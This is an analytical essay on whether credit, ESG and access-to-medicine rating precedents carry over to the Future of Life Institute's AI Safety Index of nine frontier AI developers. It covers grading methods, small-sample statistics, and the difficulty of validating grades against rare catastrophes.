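# Where corporate rating precedents fail to transfer to frontier AI developers

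## How corporate ratings work and who rates frontier AI developers

A corporate rating is a short judgement of a company, usually a letter or a number, made by an outside organisation so that others do not have to study the company themselves. Bond investors have used such grades for over a century. Later, investors began to buy scores of companies' environmental and social conduct, and non-profit bodies began to publish rankings on single issues such as access to medicines. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, now receive grades too. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, has graded them in its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, covers nine companies and grades none above C+.

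People who want AI developers to take more care often cite older corporate ratings as models. Different people do different parts of the rating work, and the comparison holds better for some parts than for others.

### The rating chain

In bond rating, an agency decides which borrowers to cover, and its analysts collect evidence on each one, such as its accounts, its existing debts and the state of its industry. They then use some method to turn the evidence into a grade. Lenders use the grade to decide whether to charge a borrower more or turn it away, so a borrower with a low grade may pay down debt or sell a division to earn a better one and borrow more cheaply. Over the following years a few borrowers fail to repay, and anyone can check whether those with low grades failed more often than those with high ones.

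A rating therefore involves six steps: choosing the firms, gathering evidence, scoring it, checking the scores against outcomes, giving the scores to users who can reward or punish the firms, and seeing whether the firms change. Checking scores against outcomes deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the only step that can show a rater that its method is wrong. Without it, a rater may measure the wrong thing for years while its grades still appear to rank careful firms above careless ones.

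The links also interact. An accurate grade changes nothing unless people act on it, and when everybody acts on a bad grade the damage can be great, which is roughly what happened before 2008. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the rating agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds and so helping to set off the recession (Carrier Management, 2013). The scoring errors did so much damage because users responded strongly to the grades and bought the bonds. Proposals to put more force behind AI safety grades should take this case into account.

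### Three precedents

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, which gives the agency an incentive to be generous. Lenders, bond investors and regulators use ratings, and the large agencies rate thousands of companies, along with governments and individual securities. The larger agencies accounted for 96.5 percent of all ratings at the end of 2012, according to Carrier Management. Ratings got part of their influence from regulation. In 1936 a US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade, so a downgrade could prevent a borrower from selling bonds to banks. After the financial crisis, Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings and to watch the agencies more closely. The US securities regulator must now publish a yearly summary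 of its examinations of the agencies, including their responses to any material deficiencies (SEC, 2025).

The main strength of credit ratings is that they can be tested against a clear outcome. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues, writing for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, point out that a borrower either defaults or does not, which gives a binary check on the grade. The rating agencies' own default studies rely on this check.

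An ESG rating is a commercial score of a company's environmental, social and governance performance or risk. Investors are the main customers, and ICMA's *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), a staff paper from a bond-market trade association, describes a surge in their demand for such information. MSCI, a large provider of indices and ratings, showed scores for 9,052 issuers in April 2026. Its ratings run from AAA to CCC, and its *ESG Ratings* names pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments and asset managers as users. MSCI rates companies relative to their industry, so an oil company is compared with other oil companies. It defines the relevant risks as ones that may bring financial loss or benefit to the company, so the rating concerns risks to the company more than harm the company may cause. Rated companies are also customers. According to *How companies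 leverage our data and analytics*, MSCI offers them tools for comparing themselves with their peers, and it offers provisional ratings to companies that have no rating yet.

ESG ratings have no single event equivalent to default for credit ratings. Kumar and colleagues regard this as inherent, because some investors care most about a firm's effect on the climate, others care most about the climate's effect on the firm, and raters serve different customers. They also think investors rely on ESG ratings less mechanically than on credit ratings. In a 2020 survey they cite, around 55 percent of investors named the ratings as a source for judging ESG performance, about as many as named direct engagement with companies, and most large institutions produce their own scores. Kumar and colleagues are arguing against licensing ESG raters as if they were credit agencies, and they concede that some large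 investors rely too heavily on a purchased score. Even so, the contrast with credit ratings is hard to dispute, since a poor ESG grade seldom triggers a forced sale.

An accountability index is a public ranking of companies on one social issue, usually published by a non-profit. Donors tend to fund it, and anyone can read it for free. Its likely readers are journalists, campaigners, officials, the companies' own staff and some investors. It covers few companies compared with financial ratings. The Access to Medicine Index, for instance, ranks about twenty large pharmaceutical companies on their efforts to get their products to people in poorer countries. No lender has to act on such a ranking. When a ranking influences companies, it does so because they want to avoid the embarrassment of coming last and be able to publicize coming first.

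The FLI Index belongs to this third family. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, its organisers want to make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Much of the confusion about AI safety grades starts when people compare this accountability index with credit ratings, which are backed by a record of defaults and used by lenders.

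### Safety frameworks, the main document under review

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Outsiders get much of what they can learn about how the developer handles these risks from this framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

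The company's commitments depend on what its models can do. It names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or an AI system that can do AI research by itself, and for each it describes the level of capability at which the danger becomes serious. It tests new models against these levels and promises to add safeguards to a model that reaches one, or to hold it back. How precisely the company describes a level matters a great deal. An outsider can tell whether a model has reached a set score on a known test, but the company decides what counts as "significant uplift".

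Five of the nine developers in the July 2026 Index had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had none. FLI's reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative even in the better frameworks, and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews release decisions. The reviewers found no defined decision-maker and no advisory or audit body at xAI, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

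xAI has a written framework and received a D in this part of the Index. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework and received a D-. Reviewers gave both companies some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing general safety commitments. The small gap may reflect generosity towards the two Chinese firms or a low opinion of xAI's document, but either way the grade measures more than whether a company has published a policy.

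### How FLI graded nine companies in July 2026

FLI chose companies based on their models' ranking on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and on their continued investment in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which helps explain why it included Mistral, the French developer, for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research effort.

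Staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company a survey on 20 April. The survey covered whistleblowing policies (16 questions), outside testing before release (6), the use of models inside the company (3), and safety practices, frameworks and teams (9). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

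The staff sorted this material into grading sheets under 37 indicators in six domains. As background for the reviewers, not as a marking scheme, the sheets also described the Chinese regulatory system and compared the indicators with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and recent laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers looked at | Highest grade, July 2026 |
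|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, bug bounties | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, reported incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
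| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing rules and record | B (Anthropic) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, stance on regulation | B+ (Anthropic) |

Reported incidents count toward the grade here, under Current Harms. Defaults can be used to test a credit rating because they happen after the rating is assigned and are not inputs to it. An incident that has already lowered a company's score cannot also be used to confirm that the score was right.

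Seven volunteer reviewers did the scoring. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China; and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford and was new to the panel. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their expertise. FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could count outside testing far more than bug bounties and another could do the opposite. MSCI's letters compare a firm with its industry, so some firm is bound to look good, but FLI's standards are absolute and every company can fail. In Existential Safety, six of the nine got an F.

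The arithmetic after that is simple. Letters become points on the US college scale (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F). FLI averages the reviewers' points within each domain and then averages the six domains with equal weight:

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{d,r}\right)$$

Here $g_{d,r}$ is the number of points that reviewer $r$ gives a company in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. Gaining a full letter grade in one domain raises the overall score by one sixth of a point. The increase is the same whether the company improves in Information Sharing, by publishing more, or in Existential Safety, by producing a credible plan to keep control of very powerful systems. A reader who thinks Existential Safety matters ten times as much will want to use the domain grades instead of the total. FLI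 keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

### The results, and what moved since December 2025

The table sets the July 2026 results beside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Change in score | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
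| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | -0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | -0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 (C) | -0.07 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 (D) | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 (D) | -0.24 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 (D-) | -0.11 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 (D) | -0.52 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 (D) | -0.55 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | not graded | n/a | No |

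The letter grades can mislead. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03, from just above the 2.3 cutoff to just below it. One sentence in FLI's report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the report's score table and the Axios news report *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give it a C. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, which is no meaningful difference with seven reviewers, not all of whom graded every domain. The gap between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth does look solid. At 0.69 points, it is larger than the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

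Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions scored lower in July, though the top three dropped only slightly. Only Meta's score rose, moving it from sixth place to fourth. Its Safety Frameworks grade went from D+ to C- after it published a more detailed document, and its Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+. Its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with its grades dropping from D to F in Governance & Accountability and from C to D in Information Sharing. It also stopped answering the survey for the July edition, but the published grades do not show how much the missing answers affected its results.

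Some of the movement in scores may come from changes to the index itself. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept 35 indicators from December and added two, on major incidents and on military use, both in Current Harms. It also added a member to the panel. These changes are modest, and FLI says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time. But scores at the bottom of the table have swung widely. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), then rose to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47, all within a year. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, went from 0.62 to 1.12 to 0.88. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 over the same three editions. When a company discloses little, reviewers have to decide how to interpret the missing information, and interpreting it differently could account for swings of this size. Real changes in practice could also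 account for them, and the total scores don't show which explanation is right.

Mistral rejected its result, telling the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models (published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify, while several higher-rated companies keep theirs closed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that the Institute had approached Mistral many times and received no answer to its survey. Mistral's objection has some substance, because a few indicators assume that a company controls its product, and a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own machines. But the objection does not explain why Mistral has no published framework of its own, since Meta has also released open models and has published one.

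The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its Index in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter 2025 edition on 2 December, the day it appeared. FLI's home page lists the summer 2026 edition among its recent projects, and no later one. Other ratings are narrower. For example, SaferAI, a non-profit, rates the published frameworks, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosure.

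### Five places where the chain may break

Sceptics about applying corporate ratings to frontier AI developers can point to five differences. First, there are few firms to compare. MSCI can compare a company with an industry of its peers, while FLI rates only nine developers, spread over three continents and at least two ways of releasing models. Second, frontier AI has no outcome record for the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, so grades can't be tested against past events as bond ratings can be tested against defaults. Third, policies and models change within months and sometimes weeks, so a grade may describe a company's previous rules and previous model. Fourth, sceptics claim that no investor mandate (a standing instruction or policy) obliges funds to consider AI safety when they invest or vote. Fifth, some raters have advocacy ties. FLI, for example, lists policy advocacy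 among its activities, alongside the research that produces the Index.

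## Comparing nine companies instead of thousands

ESG raters cover very large numbers of companies. MSCI said in June 2024 that it covered more than 17,000 issuers, a broader count than the 9,052 whose scores it displayed in April 2026. The Good Lobby (2024), a non-profit that publishes scorecards on ESG raters, reports that MSCI sorts companies into 163 sub-industries and judges each sub-industry on two to seven environmental and social issues. An even split would put 56 to 104 companies in each, depending on which count is used. The real groups vary in size, but a typical bank or drug maker can be compared with many peers, while FLI covers only nine companies in total.

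### What large numbers make possible

MSCI's letter grades compare a company with others in its industry. Analysts score the company on each issue that matters in its line of business and take a weighted average. MSCI then converts that average into a position relative to the industry, a committee may override the result, and the final figure becomes a letter. MSCI (2020) warns that the letters are "not absolute". MSCI (2024) calls companies rated AAA or AA leaders, those rated B or CCC laggards, and the rest average. According to The Good Lobby (2023), MSCI scores governance on an absolute 0 to 10 scale for all companies, though that score also feeds into the industry-relative letter.

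Rating companies against others in their industry suits a pension fund that has to hold both oil and bank shares. The fund wants to know which oil companies handle their risks better, and a scale that gave them all a poor grade would be no help. In an industry of a hundred companies, the average also barely moves when one joins or leaves.

A rater that covers many companies can also test its grades. Every month, MSCI adjusts the scores of the companies in its global share index for sector, region and size, sorts the companies into five groups by score, and compares the next month's share returns of the top and bottom groups. It reports that the best-rated companies did better over the years, chiefly because their earnings were better. This evidence comes from the company selling the ratings, and it concerns returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else, but anybody with the data can repeat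 the test. Nine companies are too few for it, because the five groups would average fewer than two companies each.

A user with a big portfolio can also tolerate errors in individual grades. Suppose a rater's grades are typically off by half a point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 500 holdings, the average error shrinks to about 0.5/√500, or 0.02 points. Over nine, it shrinks only to 0.17, and hardly anyone reads the FLI Index to learn the average of nine companies. People want to know about a particular company, such as Anthropic or xAI, and its grade is still typically off by half a point.

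Rating only nine companies also costs more per company, because much of the expense of designing a method, training analysts and building software is the same for ten companies as for ten thousand. If a method costs 900,000 dollars to develop, a rater with 9,000 companies spends 100 dollars on each, and a rater with nine spends 100,000. MSCI describes a team of more than 200 analysts who work with machine-learning tools. With 17,000 issuers, that is up to 85 per analyst. FLI has seven experts for nine companies, so it can have a professor of computer science read one company's plan for controlling very capable systems, which no rater could afford to do for 17,000 companies.

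### Testing a correlation with nine companies

Suppose a researcher checks whether FLI's grades predict a later outcome, such as how well each company's models resist attack in independent tests, and finds a correlation of 0.5. A correlation ranges from -1 to 1 and is near 0 when two things have no linear relationship. A result of 0.5 would be respectable for a rating, but how far to trust it depends on the number of companies.

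The usual method comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Correlations cannot go beyond 1 or -1, which makes the errors around them lopsided, so Fisher stretched the scale:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right), \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation and $n$ is the number of companies. On the stretched scale, the errors roughly follow a bell curve, and their typical size, the standard error $SE$, depends only on $n$.

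For a correlation of 0.5, $z$ is half the natural logarithm of 3, or 0.549. With 900 companies the standard error is 1/√897, or 0.033. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.484 to 0.615. The last step is to undo the stretching:

$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

This gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.55. With nine companies, the standard error is 1/√6, or 0.408. The interval is -0.251 to 1.349 on the stretched scale, which converts back to -0.25 to 0.87. The researcher's 0.5 could therefore come from a rating that tracks the outcome closely, is unrelated to it, or is slightly negatively correlated with it.

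| Companies | Standard error of z | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 | Smallest correlation distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.243 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.408 | -0.25 to 0.87 | 0.66 |

If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of the nine companies that FLI grades would find a statistically significant result only about 27 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would require 29 companies.

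The formula also assumes that scores are spread fairly smoothly, and FLI's are not. Across the eight companies in both of the last two editions, the December 2025 and July 2026 scores correlate at 0.96, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other five. Among those five alone, the correlation is 0.14. Anything else that sets the three apart, such as a larger safety staff or a longer public record, would correlate with the scores about as strongly.

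The five companies that answered FLI's survey were also the top five of the nine it ranked. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen by chance one time in 126, the number of ways to pick five companies out of nine. But nine companies are too few to separate the possible explanations. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing, the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and a company with good practices has more reason to answer. With hundreds of companies, a researcher could compare ones that differ in little except whether they answered. The nearest thing to such a pair here is Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, and they finished 0.01 points apart.

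Sampling error does not matter if the question is only which of the nine companies had the better grades in July 2026. Pollsters need margins of error because they question a thousand people out of millions, while FLI grades most of the leading frontier developers. But readers want to learn something from a rating about next year or the next model, and for that purpose nine results are a small sample of what such companies might do. Another edition would add less information than nine new companies would, because the same companies return with similar scores. If both the grades and the outcome correlated at 0.9 from one edition to the next, four editions of nine companies would provide about as much information as ten independent observations, not 36.

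### A gap of 0.01 points

In July, Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. If one of five reviewers in a domain raised a D- to a D, the domain score would rise by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Raising an F to a D- adds 0.7 to a reviewer's grade, which would raise the overall score by nearly 0.02 even if all seven reviewers graded the domain. Alibaba Cloud has an F in both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, so it could have come fifth if one reviewer in either domain had given it a D- instead of an F.

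Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the 0.01 difference. Both companies got a D-, so readers would lose nothing if FLI printed only the letter grades here.

### Best in a class that may be failing

Anthropic leads the Index with a C+. A rater who used MSCI's bands on these nine companies would probably call it a leader, which sounds much better. Both labels could be correct, because a company can earn a C+ and still rank above its peers. A fund has to put its money somewhere, so it can use a ranking even when all the choices are poor. But a government can't use a ranking to find out whether the industry takes enough care.

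Peer-relative grades also don't show changes shared by the whole group. If all nine companies had scored a quarter of a point lower in July, every rank and every distance from the average would have been the same. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These are the top four companies in the Index, so comparing them with one another would barely show the change.

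FLI's absolute standards avoid this problem, but reviewers may find them hard to keep to. In its summary, FLI praises Anthropic for a "comparatively detailed" framework and Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers. People who read nine files side by side will compare them regardless of their instructions. FLI supplies the requirements of laws and codes only as background. Tying each grade to a specific requirement would make the standard more consistent, but would leave reviewers less room for judgement.

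### Who gets into the class

In a small group, adding or removing one company can change whether another is above or below average. The nine July scores average 1.27, which puts Meta, at 1.32, slightly above average. Without Mistral, which FLI added for this edition, the average would be 1.39. Without DeepSeek, which FLI kept as an exception, it would be 1.38. Either change would put Meta below average. In a group of a hundred, adding a company with a score as low as Mistral's would move the average by only about a hundredth of a point. Meta's D+ would be the same in each case, because the reviewers were not grading it against the average.

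FLI selects companies using a leaderboard, continued investment and regional spread. Each rule is sensible on its own, but a leaderboard of released models leaves out any company that does not release its best systems. It also leaves out most companies with weaker models, so the Index cannot be used to find out whether developers behind the frontier are more or less careful than those at it. DeepSeek, which released its V4 model after FLI's April selection date, might have qualified without an exception if the date had been later.

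The regional rule shapes some of the headline findings. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) contrasts the European Union's lead in AI safety regulation with the last place of its top AI company. That finding is about Mistral, the only European entry. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and a US parent, and FLI evidently counts it as American. If it counted as European, Europe would have third place as well as ninth. FLI also argues that inadequate safety is a global problem, since the US, China and Europe each have one company with a failing grade. That may well be right, but Europe could have a failing company only because FLI had put a European company on the list, and one company is weak evidence about a continent.

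### How the Access to Medicine Index manages with twenty

The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, has ranked small groups of drug companies since 2008. The tenth edition of its ranking came out on 10 November 2026 and covers 20 companies, according to the foundation's *Pharmaceutical companies are showing what's possible on access to medicine*.

The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* sets out 29 indicators in three areas. Governance covers such things as board-level responsibility and the way a company counts the patients it reaches. Research and development covers work on products that poorer countries need, and plans for getting new products to them. Product delivery includes pricing, licences, supply and local manufacturing. The three areas have fixed weights:

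$$S = 0.15\,G + 0.30\,R + 0.55\,P$$

A company that gains a point in product delivery ($P$) adds 0.55 to its total, compared with 0.15 for a point in governance ($G$). FLI weights its domains equally, while the Foundation gives delivery more than half the weight. Readers may dispute that choice, but they can see the weights and recalculate the scores with different ones.

The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking* for 2026 scores companies from 0 to 5. Novartis comes first with 3.86 and AbbVie last with 1.29. Some gaps between companies are also meaningless in this ranking. Astellas, Eli Lilly and Daiichi Sankyo are 17th, 18th and 19th with 1.67, 1.66 and 1.65.

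Twenty companies are also too few for much statistical testing, as the table of intervals shows. The Access to Medicine Foundation uses correlations to find indicators that overlap. A sample of 20 is large enough for that, because a correlation of 0.95 has an interval of 0.88 to 0.98. The Foundation decides what belongs in the Index by consultation. For the 2026 edition it consulted more than 80 companies, governments, investors, campaign groups and other experts, and a committee of 14 approved the result. It published the method in October 2025 and trained the companies in it the next month, a year before the ranking appeared.

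The Foundation can manage without a large sample because it sets out what a large drug company ought to do and checks whether each one does it, rather than making predictions. For example, information on the other nineteen companies does not help it determine whether one company has a plan for getting a new medicine to patients in Kenya.

Its standards are not wholly fixed, however. When most companies score well on an indicator, the Foundation may make the indicator stricter or retire it. It dropped one on building access to medicine into corporate strategy because companies had improved so much. Scores from different editions are therefore only roughly comparable, but they can still show that a company rose in the ranking while its score fell, which can happen when other companies' scores fall further. Swissinfo's *Corporate efforts to expand access to medicine stumble* reports that Novartis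 rose from fourth place in 2022 to first in 2024. Yet its score of 3.78 was lower than its score two years earlier, according to The Medicine Maker's *Analyzing Access*. Down To Earth's *Pharmaceutical companies need to step up to reach patients in LMICs* (2024) reports that the industry's overall performance declined over the same period.

The Foundation chooses companies by revenue, market value and the relevance of their products. It accepts large differences in size (Johnson & Johnson's revenue is about 18 times Eisai's) but leaves out companies that make only generic medicines because they have a different role. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark* (2026) does include generic manufacturers, and it divides 25 companies into seven large research-based firms, ten generic manufacturers and eight smaller firms. FLI could answer part of Mistral's complaint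 in the same way, by setting separate standards for developers of open models. These would need to be absolute standards, which can be applied even to a single company, because a grade relative to peers would be worthless in a group of two or three.

Much of the practical value is in the written assessments. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *2024 Access to Medicine Index* (2024) came with a report card for each company, listing its strengths and weaknesses, the reasons for its change in rank and specific opportunities to improve. FLI writes shorter assessments. It advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the internal safety group, Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, and Meta to set up audits of its safety framework. A manager can act on advice like this without knowing how any other company did. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received the same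 three recommendations, word for word, which might be necessary when a rater covers thousands of companies but isn't when it covers nine.

None of this proves that the Access to Medicine Index has improved access to medicine. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *20 years of the Index* claims that the ranking has helped change how drug companies approach access, and the Foundation reports that access plans now cover 69 percent of late-stage products, more than triple the share in 2018. Companies might have made these plans anyway, and a comparison of 20 rated firms that includes no similar unrated ones can't show whether they would have. The Foundation can at least look at concrete results. Novartis (2026), for instance, says that it reached 304 million patients in 2025, 30 million of them through its access programmes.

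There are too few frontier AI developers to grade them relative to one another or to validate the grades statistically, but a reviewer can still rate each company against an absolute standard, give written reasons and advise it on what to change. The company can dispute all of this using the evidence in its own file. Neither can point to a record showing that developers with better grades turned out to be safer.

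## Rating the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened

Every year S&P Global Ratings, a large credit rating agency, reviews which of its rated companies failed to pay their debts and what ratings they had held beforehand. Its *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers 3,556 defaults since 1981. The annual number of defaults fell by another 19 percent in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*.

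### What a credit rater learns from defaults

The table gives the percentage of companies in each grade that defaulted within a year.

| Grade at start of year | Average, 1981–2024 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
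| BB | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| B | 2.93 | 0.25 | 4.09 | 10.87 | 1.72 |
| CCC/C | 26.12 | 15.24 | 27.27 | 49.46 | 28.36 |

On average, B companies defaulted about 20 times as often as BBB companies, and CCC/C companies about nine times as often as B companies. Deciding what counts as a default takes some judgement. Nearly 60 percent of the 2024 cases were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gets its lenders to accept less than it promised them. But S&P applies one definition to every borrower, and outsiders can look up most of the events it counts.

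S&P sums up the accuracy of its ranking in a number called the Gini ratio. Pick at random one company that defaulted during the year and one that did not. Let $P$ be the chance that the defaulter had the lower grade, counting a tie as half. Then

$$G = 2P - 1$$

A rater who assigned grades at random would score about 0, and one whose defaulters all ranked below every other company would score 100 percent. S&P Global Ratings scored 89.4 percent in 2024, which makes $P$ about 95 percent. Its average since 1981 is 82.9 percent over one year and falls to 69.2 percent over seven, because companies with good grades have more time to deteriorate. KBRA's *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with a ten-year default rate for ratings below investment grade nearly 18 times that of investment-grade ratings.

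The Gini ratio measures only how well ratings rank companies by default risk. Companies rated B defaulted at a rate of 0.25 percent in 2007 and 10.87 percent in 2009, so a B rating does not stand for a fixed probability of default. S&P describes its ratings as a view of the rank order of default risk. The ratio also varies more from year to year in smaller groups. Its standard deviation was 19.6 points for financial companies and 5.8 points for the larger group of non-financial companies.

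There is less evidence that ESG ratings predict outcomes. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, compared companies' later environmental performance with their ratings from KLD, a US rater that later became part of MSCI. KLD listed environmental "concerns", such as fines and heavy emissions, separately from "strengths", such as pollution-prevention programmes. Companies with more concerns later polluted slightly more and broke more environmental rules, and the difference was statistically significant. The strengths did not predict either pollution or violations. This is one study of one rater, from a time when companies disclosed less, but it should worry anyone who grades AI developers, because a published safety framework resembles KLD's strengths much more than its concerns.

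### Mortgage bonds before 2008

Credit agencies rated mortgage bonds badly even though they had plenty of data on individual borrowers. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Corporate ratings held up far better in the same crisis. Only 14 investment-grade companies, or 0.42 percent, defaulted in 2008, and no grade had a higher default rate than the grade below it.

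A mortgage bond starts as a pool of home loans. The bank that assembles it sets the order in which investors are repaid, so those first in line lose money only if a great many households stop paying. The rating on their share therefore depends on how likely the households are to default together, which is different from how likely each one is to default.

Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default in a given year, and the investors who are paid first lose money only if more than 20 loans default. If the loans default independently, those investors have about a 1 in 48 million chance of a loss. Now suppose that house prices slump across the whole country in one year out of 20. Each loan has a 30 percent chance of default in a slump and about a 3.7 percent chance in other years. The overall chance of default is still 5 percent for each loan, but the investors who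 are paid first now have about a 1 in 20 chance of a loss, because nearly every slump causes more than 20 defaults.

A rater could easily miss this. About 36 percent of the time, twenty years of records would contain no slump and would show a steady default rate of 3.7 percent. The agencies had data on millions of loans, but US house prices had not fallen nationwide on anything like that scale since the 1930s. The agencies also had other problems, including fees from the banks whose bonds they graded and false information on many loan applications. But even an honest agency with accurate loan files would have had to guess how the loans would behave in a slump.

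### Twenty-seven firm-years

AI raters have to make a harder guess. No frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks address, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help. To see how much comfort this offers, count one company observed for one year as a firm-year. The nine developers in FLI's Index, over three years, make 27 firm-years, on the generous assumption that all nine were at the frontier throughout. If each has the same annual probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and the firm-years are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{27}$. The highest risk that the record leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

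$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/27} \approx 0.105$$

So the record is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 10.5 percent per company. At that level, there would be a 63 percent chance each year that at least one of the nine companies would cause a catastrophe. Few people believe the risk is that high, but a lower estimate has to be based on something other than the record.

The same formula shows how long a rater would have to wait to see a catastrophe.

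| Annual risk per company | Chance of no event in 27 firm-years | Firm-years for a 95% chance of at least one event | Years with nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 29 | 3 |
| 5% | 25% | 59 | 7 |
| 1% | 76% | 299 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 | 333 |

An annual risk of 1 percent per firm and one of 0.1 percent would both probably produce the existing record of 27 firm-years without a catastrophe. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the higher risk a 44 percent chance after seeing that record.

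Even one catastrophe would not be enough to validate a rating. Suppose companies with poor grades have a 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe and companies with good grades have a 1 percent risk, a difference that would make the rating very useful. A researcher would need about 2,300 firm-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Nine companies would take more than 500 years to accumulate the total for both groups. S&P's default counts and rates imply that it rated about 6,800 companies at the start of 2024, so it gathered more firm-years in that year than nine AI developers would in 700 years.

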